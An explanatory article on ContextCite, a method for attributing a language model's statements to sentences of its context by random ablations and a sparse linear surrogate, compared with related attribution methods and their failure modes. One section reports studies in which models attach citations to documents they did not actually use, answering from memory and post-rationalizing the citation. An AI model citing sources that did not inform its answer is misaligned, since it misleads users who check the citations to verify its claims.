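# ContextCite: Tracing a Language Model's Statements to Its Context

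## What question does ContextCite answer?

ContextCite is a method for finding which parts of the text given to a language model led it to make a particular statement. A language model is a program that writes by predicting text piece by piece. Many assistants built on such models look up articles and give them to the model along with the user's question. The supplied text is called the context. Benjamin Cohen-Wang, Harshay Shah, Kristian Georgiev and Aleksander Madry, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published ContextCite in 2024.

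The method is meant for someone who has given a model some articles, received an answer, and wants to know where one sentence of it came from. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) start with the example of someone reading recent news, which they first illustrate with a document about the 2024 solar eclipse. A user in Boston asks when and where to see it, and the model replies that Boston will get only a partial eclipse and suggests Maine, which is on the path of totality. They trace the advice about Maine to a sentence describing the path from Mexico to Texas to Maine. The user could confirm that Maine is a good choice by reading the document, but couldn't tell from reading alone whether the model took Maine from that sentence or had already learned it in training.

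### The probability of a statement

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software draws one. Write C for the context, Q for the query (the user's question) and r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the tokens of the response R. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

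p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × p(r₃ | C, Q, r₁, r₂) × …

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. This product becomes tiny for long responses, so researchers usually work with its logarithm (here the natural logarithm, about −1.02).

Running the model over an existing response gives the probability of each token without generating any new text. ContextCite depends on repeating this calculation with a different context, which shows how probable the same response would have been.

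Usually the user cares about one claim and not the entire response. A statement, in the paper's sense, is any unbroken run of tokens from the response, whether a phrase or a full sentence. Its probability covers only its own tokens, with the earlier part of the response held in place:

p(rᵢ, …, rⱼ | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Cohen-Wang, Shah and Georgiev's public Python package, context_cite, comes with an example that gives a small model the opening of a well-known machine-learning paper and asks which GPUs (a type of processor) were used for training. The model answers that eight P100 GPUs were used for training on an English-to-German translation task. The paper mentions the P100s at the end of its introduction and the German task in its abstract, so the two parts of the answer may well come from different places. The package can score the phrase about the task separately.

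ContextCite keeps the earlier response fixed when it removes sources, which can lower a document's score. If the model's first sentence names Maine and its third repeats the name, the third stays probable without the eclipse document because the model can still copy the name from the first. The document's low score would then be correct by the definition, but somewhat misleading to a user who reads only the third sentence.

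### Sources and ablations

A source is a part of the context that can be scored, such as a document, paragraph, sentence or single word. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences and split the context with standard software. Context attribution is the task of scoring each source by its importance to a statement the model generated. Formally, a context attribution method τ takes d sources s₁, …, s_d and returns d numbers. Any rule that outputs d numbers satisfies this formal definition, so we also need to define "importance".

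ContextCite measures how the probability of a statement changes when some sources are removed from the context, which is called ablation. A list of ones and zeros, v, records which sources stay. With four sources, v = (1, 0, 1, 1) removes the second. ABLATE(C, v) stands for the shortened context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the words outright and mention replacing them with a placeholder as an alternative. For one dataset of short titled documents, they keep a document's title as long as at least one of its sentences remains.

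### Causing a statement and supporting it

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that two research fields used "attribution" to mean different things, and proposed a name for each meaning. Corroborative attribution finds the sources that support a statement, while contributive attribution finds the sources that caused the model to make it.

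Cohen-Wang gave an example of the difference in MIT's *Citation tool offers a new approach to trustworthy AI-generated content* (2024). Someone asks an assistant how many parameters GPT-4o has (parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts). The assistant finds an article with a figure of 1 trillion for GPT-4, an older model with a similar name, and reports that figure for GPT-4o. Nothing in the article supports the claim, so a corroborative search may well find nothing. But the sentence about GPT-4 caused the claim, so a contributive method should return it. A user who sees that sentence next to the claim can quickly spot the confusion.

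Conversely, an article may support a statement without having caused it if the model learned the fact in training and would have stated it anyway. A contributive method should then give every source a score near zero.

Support is a relation between two pieces of text. As Worledge and colleagues point out, it holds no matter which model produced the statement. Causation depends on the model, because the same sentence can affect one model's answer but not another's.

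Worledge and colleagues formally defined contributive attribution in terms of training data, comparing a model with one trained without the source in question. In an appendix, they suggest applying the idea to text in the context by asking what the output would have been without the source. ContextCite addresses this second version, which is far easier to experiment on because removing a sentence from the context only requires running the existing model again, while removing a document from the training data requires training a new model.

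### Why a model's own citations do not settle it

Many assistants already print citations, but these do not establish that the model used the cited documents. A model that writes its own citation markers produces them by predicting tokens, like the rest of its output. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on it. Suppose a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or answered from memory and then attached the closest matching document. The paper calls the second behaviour post-rationalization.

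To look for it, they took short statements, two to four tokens on average, from the cited answers of Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents. They pasted each statement into a document that gave no real evidence for it and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 57 percent of cases when it was a retrieved document the model had not cited before, and in 12 percent when it was a random document.

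Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model. They added a control without the planted words and counted every case, including those where the statement did not reappear. Their rates were lower, at 14 to 15 percent on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9 percent on a third, and 3 percent on web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After they appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

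The gap between 57 and 14 percent probably reflects differences in both the models and the counting rules, so neither number is a general rate. The planting test shows that a few matching words can be enough to move the citation. That makes the citation weak evidence about what the model used, even though the test doesn't show where the answer came from.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, come closer to showing where an answer originates. They replaced a fact, typically a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked again. If a model still gave the original fact, they counted the claim as coming from memory. Across six models, this held for 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims they could classify. The rate varied with how far off the false date was. For one model, it rose from 4.6 percent when the date was a few years off to 16.3 percent when it was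 more than a century off. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages. Software that judges whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at distinguishing claims from memory from those taken from the passages.

### Testing an attribution by deletion

One can test a contributive attribution by removing the source. If the source led to the statement, the statement should become less probable. In an example from MIT, an assistant has read an article on cacti and explains that their spines are a defence against herbivores. If it relied on the article's sentence about protection from herbivores, deleting that sentence should make the explanation much less likely. A model that had learned about cactus spines in training might still give the explanation, and a small drop in probability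 would then be the right result.

The same check works on citations that a model wrote itself. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, apply it in two directions. Let r be the statement and E the set of cited sentences:

necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C)

Suppose the statement has probability 0.5 with the full context, 0.05 without the cited sentences and 0.4 with only those sentences. Necessity is log(0.5/0.05), about 2.30, and sufficiency is log(0.4/0.5), about −0.22. The statement depends heavily on the cited sentences, and those sentences alone make it nearly as likely as the full context does. Chuang and colleagues add the two numbers and use the sum as a reward for choosing better citations and for training models to write them.

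To compare attribution methods, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures. The top-k log-probability drop is the necessity formula applied to the k sources that a method τ scores highest:

Top-k-drop(τ) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | ABLATE(C, v_top-k(τ)), Q)

Here v_top-k(τ) is the ablation that deletes those k sources. When the subject is one statement, the measure uses the probability of that statement instead of the probability of R. Suppose a statement has probability 0.60 and k is 1. Method A gives its highest score to the second sentence, and deleting that sentence lowers the probability to 0.03, a log-probability drop of log(0.60/0.03), or about 3.0. Method B gives its highest score to the fourth sentence, and deleting that one lowers the probability only to 0.50, a drop of about 0.18, so Method A has found the more important source. The measure depends only on which sources are in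 the top k, so a method could order the rest at random without affecting its result.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) takes all the scores into account. One draws m random ablations v₁, …, v_m and measures the probability f(v) of the response, or of the chosen statement, under each. The predicted effect of an ablation is the sum of the scores of the sources it keeps, written f̂(v) = ⟨τ(s₁, …, s_d), v⟩. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation ρ between the two lists:

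LDS(τ) = ρ({f(v₁), …, f(v_m)}, {f̂(v₁), …, f̂(v_m)})

It equals 1 when the scores put the ablations in exactly the right order, lies around 0 when the orders are unrelated, and falls to −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Take three sources with scores 5, 2 and 0.5, and four ablations:

| Sources kept | Predicted effect | Measured probability |
|---|---|---|
| first and second | 7.0 | 0.70 |
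| first and third | 5.5 | 0.40 |
| second and third | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| third only | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The scores rank the top two rows correctly and swap the bottom two. Two ranks are off by one place each, so ρ = 1 − 6 × (1 + 1)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Because ρ depends only on order, doubling every score or replacing the probabilities with their logarithms would not change it. A high LDS therefore means that the scores rank deletions well, but they may still be wrong about how far the probability will fall.

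### Publication and forerunners

Cohen-Wang and colleagues presented an early version of ContextCite in 2024 at "Foundation Models in the Wild", a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. They released the full paper as a preprint in September, along with the code, and presented the work in December in the main track of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. The group belongs to MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Its senior member, Madry, was also a researcher at OpenAI at the time.

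The paper introduced the name "context attribution", but earlier work had addressed parts of the problem. Besides the appendix by Worledge and colleagues, Gabriele Sarti and colleagues had compared translation models' predictions with and without context in 2023. Jirui Qi and colleagues extended that work to answers drawn from retrieved documents at about the same time as ContextCite appeared. The LDS comes from a 2023 paper that Georgiev and Madry co-wrote on tracing predictions to training examples. The basic technique is also older than ContextCite. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which score the features of an input, and datamodels, which score training examples, all fit a simple model to the effects of removing parts of the data.

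## How does ContextCite compute its scores, and what does that cost?

ContextCite applies this technique to the sentences of a context. It deletes a random half of them, measures how probable the statement still is, and repeats this a few dozen times. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the result from which sentences were kept, and its coefficients are the scores.

With d sources and n ablations, the algorithm of Cohen-Wang and colleagues runs as follows:

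1. Draw n ablation vectors v₁, …, v_n. Each vector keeps each source with probability 1/2, independently of the others.
2. For each vector, run the model on the shortened context with the statement unchanged, and record the statement's probability f(v).
3. Turn each probability into a logit, g(v) = log(f(v)/(1 − f(v))).
4. Fit the formula ĝ(v) = b + ⟨w, v⟩ to the n results. It adds the weights of the sources kept to a constant b.
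5. Return the weights w₁, …, w_d as the scores.

The formula in step 4 is the surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the language model that predicts only how ablations change this one statement's probability. The fitting method is LASSO, which picks the b and w that make this sum as small as possible:

(1/2n) × Σᵢ (g(vᵢ) − b − ⟨w, vᵢ⟩)² + λ × Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first part is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, and it drives most of them to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues always set λ to 0.01.

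### A worked example

Suppose that only two sentences, A and B, matter to a statement, and that the model gives these results:

| Sources kept | Probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.982 | 4 |
| A only | 0.731 | 1 |
| B only | 0.269 | −1 |
| neither | 0.018 | −4 |

Adding A raises the logit by 5 whether or not B is there (from −4 to 1, or from −1 to 4). Adding B raises it by 3 either way. The formula with b = −4 and weights 5 and 3 therefore fits all four rows exactly. Fitting these rows with the penalty lowers each weight by 0.04, to 4.96 and 2.96. If a third sentence had an accidental weight smaller than 0.04, the penalty would reduce that weight to zero.

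The weights describe changes in the odds, p/(1 − p). Removing A divides the odds of the statement by e⁵, about 148, and removing B divides them by e³, about 20.

### Why the algorithm takes this form

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use logits because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and a linear formula fitted to raw probabilities could predict 1.3. Logits also help with long statements, whose probabilities can be tiny. In a regression on raw probabilities, 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ are both effectively zero, but their logits differ by about 23.

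The formula is linear so that its weights can serve directly as scores. The drawback is that a linear formula assumes removing a source has the same effect whatever else is missing. The example above was built to satisfy this assumption, but it can fail in real contexts, for instance when several sentences repeat one fact.

ContextCite keeps each source sentence with probability 1/2, so each one is present in about half the runs. Every run therefore gives information about every sentence, whereas a leave-one-out run gives information only about the sentence it removes.

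LASSO matters because there are often fewer ablations than sources. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the model Llama-3-8B answers a question about January weather in Antarctica from a Wikipedia article of 98 sentences. They ran 32 ablations, so ordinary least squares could fit the 98 weights to the data perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. LASSO gave a weight of 58.1 to a sentence about temperatures on the Antarctic Peninsula and 33.9 to one about McMurdo Station. The next highest weight was 3.06, and the section heading "Ice shelves" got −1.71. When they plotted the measured logits of random ablations, the points fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the two main sentences. Removing both sentences lowered the logit by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, as in the constructed example.

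The Antarctica answer also contains a mistake. The article says that monthly mean temperatures at McMurdo range from −26 °C in August to −3 °C in January, but the model gave that whole range for January. The sentence it misread has one of the two high scores, so the user can use the scores to find it.

A weight of 58.1 for one sentence corresponds to a factor of about 10²⁵ in the odds. The factor can be this large because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a loss of one logarithmic unit on each of 58 tokens would be enough. Short answers get much smaller scores. When the same model named the party of an Australian politician, the highest-scoring sentence of the article got 0.0391, a change of 4 percent in the odds. So a user can compare the scores of two sources for one statement, but using the same cut-off for "important" across statements would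 make little sense.

### Why 32 ablations can be enough

A statement usually depends on only a few sentences in the context. To check this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each of two datasets, removed each sentence on its own, and called it relevant if the statement's probability changed at least twofold. In CNN DailyMail, a set of news articles for summarizing, 95 percent of statements had at most 11 relevant sentences. In Natural Questions, which pairs search queries with Wikipedia articles, 95 percent had at most 6, although those articles average 103 sentences.

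Statisticians have shown that when only k of d sources have any effect, a sparse regression needs on the order of k log d measurements, provided that the inputs are well-behaved, as independent coin flips are. The logarithm arises because, over n random ablations, the on-off pattern of an irrelevant source will correlate slightly with that of a relevant one by chance. The largest of these chance correlations is about √(log d / n), which grows slowly as irrelevant sources are added, so a modest increase in n is enough to distinguish relevant sources from irrelevant ones.

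For the Antarctica article, with k = 2 and d = 98, k log d is about 9. At the 95th percentile for Natural Questions, it is about 28. These numbers do not prove that 32 is enough, because the theorem leaves a constant unspecified. Length is a minor problem because the requirement grows only with log d. Going from 98 sentences to 872, the longest context in the paper's experiments, raises the requirement by about half, while doubling the number of relevant sentences doubles it.

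When fitted to few ablations, the LASSO surrogate predicted the effects of held-out ablations more accurately than a surrogate fitted by ordinary least squares. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect word-level scores to need more ablations, since a statement may depend on many individual words.

### What ContextCite takes from earlier methods

LIME explains the output of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It switches off random features of the input and fits a LASSO to the results, giving more weight to ablations that stay close to the original input. Its surrogate is therefore local, meaning that it is designed to predict the effects of small changes. ContextCite treats sources as features, replaces the classifier's output with the logit of a generated statement, and weights all ablations equally. Its surrogate therefore has to predict the effect of any ablation, including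 those that remove most of the context.

Kernel SHAP is LIME with one particular weighting, chosen so that the fitted weights estimate Shapley values. These come from game theory and credit each feature with its average contribution over all orders in which the features could be added. An ablation that keeps |v| of d features gets the weight

π(v) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |v|) × |v| × (d − |v|))

where C(d, |v|) is the number of ways to choose |v| features from d. With ten sources, an ablation that removes one of them has weight 0.1, and an ablation that removes five has weight 0.0014. Most random ablations are of the second sort, so this weighting nearly ignores them.

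Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two weightings on the top-k log-probability drop. Equal weighting consistently found sources with larger effects, and its lead was clearest when there were few ablations. This supports using equal weighting to find influential sentences with few ablations, but the test did not measure which method better estimates Shapley values, which is Kernel SHAP's goal.

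ContextCite most closely resembles datamodels and, as the paper acknowledges, takes most of its statistical method from them. Datamodels predict a model's output on a test case from which examples were in its training set, and they also use a sparse linear surrogate. ContextCite applies this approach to sources instead of training examples and changes only the sampling. Datamodels remove a fixed share of the examples each time, while ContextCite draws uniformly from all subsets of the sources.

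### What a user pays

Running the language model uses nearly all of the compute ContextCite needs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues put this at 32 times the compute needed to generate the response. That is probably somewhat high, since an ablated context is on average half as long as the original. The 32 runs are independent, so with enough hardware they can happen in parallel. Because the method works on a finished response, a user can wait to run it until a claim looks doubtful.

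ContextCite doesn't need more passes through the model to score more statements. Each pass covers every token of the response, so ContextCite can use the same 32 passes for every phrase and sentence in it. It only has to rerun the LASSO fit for each statement, which takes little compute.

How much computation ContextCite saves over leave-one-out depends on the length of the context. CNN DailyMail articles average 32 sentences, so removing each sentence in turn takes about as much computation as 32 random ablations. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, another question-answering dataset, average 166 sentences, so leave-one-out takes about five times as much computation as 32 ablations.

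ContextCite also requires the probability that the model assigns to a fixed text after a changed prompt, but it doesn't need gradients or access to the model's internals. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute this probability. Some commercial interfaces return only generated text, so the standard form of ContextCite doesn't work with them.

### Learning from attention

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that avoids new ablations for each response by using attention weights, which the model already computes. A transformer, the usual design of a language model, has many attention heads, and at each step each head spreads its attention over the earlier tokens. Averaging the weights over all heads to find the sentence that the model used works for some models but fails badly for others.

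Heads differ a lot in how useful they are. The small model Phi-3.5-mini was asked about a kicker's shortest field goal, and answered that he had made three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the article, while two other heads attended to unrelated words. AT2 therefore learns a coefficient θ for each head h in each layer ℓ:

score(s) = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh × Attn_ℓh(s)

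Attn_ℓh(s) is the head's total attention to the tokens of source s, averaged over the tokens of the statement. AT2 learns the coefficients from ablations, as ContextCite does, adjusting them to maximize the correlation between the summed scores and the measured logits. But AT2 learns one set of coefficients from many examples and then keeps it fixed.

Training AT2 took 64,000 passes, with 32 ablations for each of 2,000 examples. After that, scoring a new response took less than half the time of a single pass. A method that uses 32 passes per response would reach the same number of passes as the training after about 2,000 responses. In tests on Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 performed about as well as surrogates fitted to each response with many ablations, even though average attention did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well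 as those learned from the task itself, so one training run per model may be enough for many uses. AT2 needs the model's attention weights or the internal states from which to recompute them, which is more access than ContextCite needs.

### Faster leave-one-out

A different way to save is to make leave-one-out itself cheap. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several shortcuts:

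- **Caching.** Two contexts that differ only from the tenth sentence onward share the computation for the first nine. Reusing it should halve the work, and in practice made the method 1.6 times as fast.
- **Paragraphs first.** The program removes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the largest effects, and tests single sentences only there. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, a paragraph's effect correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' effects.
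- **A smaller model.** A small model of the same family measures how probable it finds the large model's response. Against the scores of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, those of an 8-billion model correlated at 0.94 and those of a 1-billion model at 0.88.

In a variant of the last shortcut, the small model only selects candidate sources, and the large model scores them again. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scoring sources included 85 percent of the sources that stood out for the large model.

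Together the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, so that tracing a response takes a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT matches ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less computation. But they measured accuracy as agreement with the large model's exact leave-one-out scores, whereas ContextCite estimates a source's effect across contexts with about half the sentences missing. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one alone may change nothing, while some of ContextCite's random ablations remove both. The comparison therefore shows that AttriBoT greatly reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out scores, but it doesn't establish which kind of score is more useful.

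AttriBoT's shortcuts rely on measured correlations and have no proven guarantee. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for their algorithm in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*. They give each source a number that varies continuously from 0 (fully present) to 1 (deleted), and study the statement's log-probability φ as a function of these n numbers. A single gradient computation gives the slope of φ for every source. But the slope at the starting point can be a poor estimate of the effect of a full deletion, because φ may curve between 0 and 1. The algorithm uses derivatives in random directions to estimate this curvature, then actually deletes the few sources whose estimates seem least certain.

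The guarantee depends on a condition called stability. If T⁽ʳ⁾ collects the r-th-order terms in the Taylor expansion of φ, its size must satisfy

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0

with α(B) independent of the length of the context. Complicated interactions among sources must, in other words, fade quickly. The algorithm then estimates all n leave-one-out values to an error proportional to ε, with probability 0.99, using on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε model calls. The number of sources does not appear. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm restricted to the same kind of calls can do with fewer, apart from a constant factor.

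Each call takes more compute than a ContextCite pass, since it computes gradients and higher derivatives. It is also mostly unknown whether real models are stable. The only experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a prompt of 12 short passages, one of which held the answer. The estimated size of the terms shrank over the first four orders, as stability requires. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that deleting each of the 12 passages might have been faster.

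### Models that return only text

None of these methods works through an interface that returns only text. The method in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) needs only text. It collects the target model's responses to many prompts and trains a separate network on them. This network assigns each pair of prompt and response a number called an energy, which is low when the two belong together and high when they are mismatched. A second small network then learns to pick the prompt sentences that keep the energy low for a chosen sentence of the response.

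The preparation takes 20,000 queries to the target model, and each later attribution takes none. The main method used for comparison, a version of LIME that also works from text alone, needs 1,000 queries per prompt, so the new method uses fewer queries in total for more than 20 prompts. To compare accuracy, the tests had models write short biographies from lists of facts. Each sentence was scored with the model seeing only the selected facts, and then its score without those facts was subtracted. When the score came from software that tests whether one text implies another, the difference for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.108, against 0.131 for the text-only LIME. When the score was the sentence's probability, the difference was 0.124 against 0.421. The new method may therefore be much less accurate, depending on the measure.

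Rezaee and colleagues did not test ContextCite, but they did test a version of LIME that closely resembles ContextCite because it fits a linear surrogate to the sentence's log-probability. It scored 0.149 on the first measure. They describe their own method as observational, meaning that it learns which sentences tend to go together in the model's prompts and responses. Its scores are therefore weaker evidence of what caused a statement than scores from deleting sentences and measuring the result.

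## How far can the scores be trusted?

The first evidence comes from tests that Cohen-Wang and colleagues published with the method in 2024. They took up to 1,000 examples each from the HotpotQA, TyDi QA and CNN DailyMail datasets. Two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, generated the responses. For each sentence of a response, the researchers scored the sources, then measured the LDS and the top-k log-probability drop for k = 1, 3 and 5. They averaged the results.

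The paper compares ContextCite with leave-one-out, average attention and two other ways of scoring a source. One uses gradients, which measure how much the statement's log-probability changes when the numbers representing the source's words change slightly. The other uses a separate model to compare the source's meaning with the statement's.

With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four baselines on both measures, and more ablations could improve it. At k = 1, no method can beat leave-one-out, because leave-one-out directly measures the drop used to score the methods, so any lead over it has to come from k = 3 or k = 5.

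Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. An attribution method that works well on one model may therefore do poorly on another, which is a good reason to test it on each model separately.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Llama-3-70B, using two datasets, fewer competing methods and only 32 ablations to save compute. ContextCite again outperformed the other methods. In another test, they scored single words instead of sentences on DROP, a dataset whose questions require counting and arithmetic. ContextCite still matched or beat the alternatives, but its LDS was lower than it had been for sentences. They suggest this is because the weights are less sparse and because words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, which a linear formula cannot capture.

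These results are averages over many examples, so they may not hold for a user's particular statement and context. In some contexts, the scores are wrong in predictable ways.

### Repeated information

As Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected, the linear formula can fail when several sentences repeat one fact. To see how large the failure can be, suppose m sentences state the same fact, and the model's statement has a logit of 4 if at least one of them is present and −4 if none is.

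With enough random ablations, a copy's weight is the average logit when it is present minus the average logit when it is absent. When it is present, the logit is always 4. When it is absent, the logit is still 4 unless the other m − 1 copies are missing too, which happens with probability 1/2^(m−1). The average is then 4 − 8/2^(m−1), and the weight before the LASSO penalty is

w = 8/2^(m−1) = 16/2^m

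| Copies | ContextCite weight of each | Sum of the weights | Leave-one-out score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

ContextCite does better here than leave-one-out, which gives zero as soon as there are two copies. Estimating leave-one-out more accurately, as with the algorithm of Liaw and colleagues and its proven error bound, would not help because the true value is zero. But ContextCite's weights also shrink quickly as copies are added. With nine copies, each weight is about 0.03 before the penalty, which takes 0.04 off every weight in this example and so sets them all to zero.

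Using few ablations adds another problem. With five copies, a random ablation removes all of them only once in 32 times on average, so in about 36 percent of runs with 32 ablations, none would remove all five. The logit would then be 4 every time, and all five sentences would get a score of zero.

The weights also don't show how the sources interact. Suppose instead that the statement needs two different sentences, so that the logit is 4 with both and −4 otherwise. Each sentence gets a weight of 4, the same as if the two were copies. Leave-one-out distinguishes these cases, because removing one sentence makes the statement unlikely if both are needed but has no effect if they are copies. A user who sees two equal scores can therefore delete each sentence in turn to check whether the statement needs both.

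Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real documents in *One Fact, Many Places*. They gave the model Qwen3-4B six pages of text at a time from long reports, papers and financial filings, and ran ContextCite with 128 ablations over blocks of text. When the fact appeared only once, its block had an average rank of 2.7. When there were copies, the block marked as the evidence fell to an average rank of 13.0 and received about a third of the score. All the copies together received about as much as a single block did without repetition, roughly as in the two-copy row above. The rankings were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 ablations, so the averages are more reliable than any one ranking.

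Such documents often repeat facts. Yuan and colleagues found that in one set of questions about long PDFs, the document exactly restated a needed fact outside the marked evidence for about a fifth of the questions. For questions about financial reports, the share was about half.

Their remedy is to remove all the copies together. When a fact had a copy, masking the marked evidence left 76 percent of Qwen3-4B's correct answers intact, but masking every copy left only 20 percent. They also built a program that searches for copies and has a model check each candidate. Masking the copies it found produced 78 percent of the extra effect of masking all the known copies, although across whole documents the program missed nearly half of the pages that held a copy.

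In ContextCite, the same idea would mean treating all the copies as one source. In the constructed example, that source would get the full weight of 8, which would show that the statement depends on the fact. It would not show which copy the model used, and no deletion can show that if the copies are interchangeable.

### Checking the fit

Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise users to leave a few ablations out of the fit and check how well the formula predicts them, for example by computing the LDS. This tests the scores on the statement the user is tracing and requires one pass through the model for each extra ablation.

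The LDS can be high even when the predictions are inaccurate, so it makes sense to look at the size of the errors as well. In the two-copy example, the fitted formula has a constant of −2 and a weight of 4 for each copy. It predicts logits of −2, 2 and 6 for zero, one and two copies, where the true values are −4, 4 and 4. Every prediction is off by 2, yet the LDS over the four possible ablations is 0.82 because the predictions are in nearly the right order.

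With five copies, the LDS over all 32 possible ablations falls to 0.31, a warning that the scores may be unreliable. But a small held-out set may miss the problem, because about 73 percent of the time, ten random ablations would include none that removes all five copies. A user who suspects repetition can check by deleting all the suspected copies together rather than relying on random ablations.

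### Statements that follow from earlier statements

A source can also score low because ContextCite keeps the earlier part of the response fixed, as with the repeated mention of Maine. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context that mentions someone's year of birth and a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite would probably trace the first sentence to the context but might find no source for the second, because the model can work out the age from the first sentence.

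A simple fix is to select both sentences as one statement. Their joint probability includes the probability of "1990", which should fall when the source is missing. The user then learns where the pair came from, but not how the second sentence depends on the first.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) applies an attribution method repeatedly to trace longer chains, using conversations in which an assistant also calls tools, such as a booking database. In one conversation, the assistant tells an airline customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single round of attribution gives the highest score to the message just before it, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Repeating the attribution leads back to an earlier message in which the assistant judged the customer eligible, and from there to the customer's stated health reason and a database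 record showing the insurance.

The procedure works backwards from the chosen statement:

1. Score every sentence in the earlier messages, give each message the score of its best sentence, and keep the top three messages.
2. If a message came from the user, stop there.
3. If it is a tool's output, go to the assistant message that called the tool.
4. If the assistant wrote it, treat it as the new statement and repeat, up to eight steps back.

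At the end, Tokengeist drops any link whose score is below 85 percent of the strongest link from the same message.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,592 statements from two collections of conversations, using several attribution methods including ContextCite. They ran ContextCite with 64 ablations and blocked the model's attention to the ablated sentences instead of deleting them. Across four small models, a single round of ContextCite found 38 to 41 percent of the original sources in the first collection, and the repeated version found 83 to 85 percent. In the second collection, where the chains were longer, a single round found 22 to 28 percent and the repeated version found 76 to 80 percent.

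Some of the improvement comes from the fixed rule in step 3, not from repeated attribution. With one model on the first collection, that rule accounted for 17.3 of the 28.4 points ContextCite gained on a score for correct links between messages. Simple attention found more of the original sources than ContextCite did, using one pass per step instead of 64.

These results call for caution for two reasons. First, language models wrote the reference answers and people checked only some of them, so the figures measure agreement with a plausible account of each conversation. Second, GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's messages in the second collection, but much smaller models computed the scores. The scores therefore show what a small model relies on when reading the conversation, which may differ from what GPT-4.1 relied on when writing its messages.

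Tokengeist also doesn't cover the "born in 1990" example, because it traces between messages, not between sentences within a single response. Tang and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

### Deletions that change other sentences

Removing a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the first sentence places John in Boston, the second places Charlie in New York, and the third says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. "He" refers to Charlie, but would refer to John if the second sentence were removed. If the model had stated that Charlie visits San Francisco, the second sentence could get a high score merely because it shows who "he" is. The score would reflect a real effect on the statement, but a user might wonder why a sentence about New York ranks so high.

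They note that other ablations might remove information more cleanly. Several are possible:

- A placeholder in the gap would signal that something is missing, so the model might be less ready to take "he" as John. It would not restore the name.
- Blocking attention, as Tang and colleagues do, keeps all the words in their positions. But the model still can't read the name "Charlie", so the reference stays broken.
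- Rewriting the last sentence as "Charlie sometimes visits San Francisco" before any ablation would repair it. The scores would then describe a slightly different text from the one the model originally read.
- Using paragraphs as sources would usually keep a pronoun together with its name, at the price of less precise scores.

Rewriting seems the best choice when single sentences matter, provided the model still finds the statement about as probable after the change.

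### Knowledge in the weights

A fact the model learned in training acts like another copy in the context, except that ablation can't remove it. If only one sentence states the fact, the logit in the constructed example stays at 4 with or without that sentence, so the sentence gets a weight of zero.

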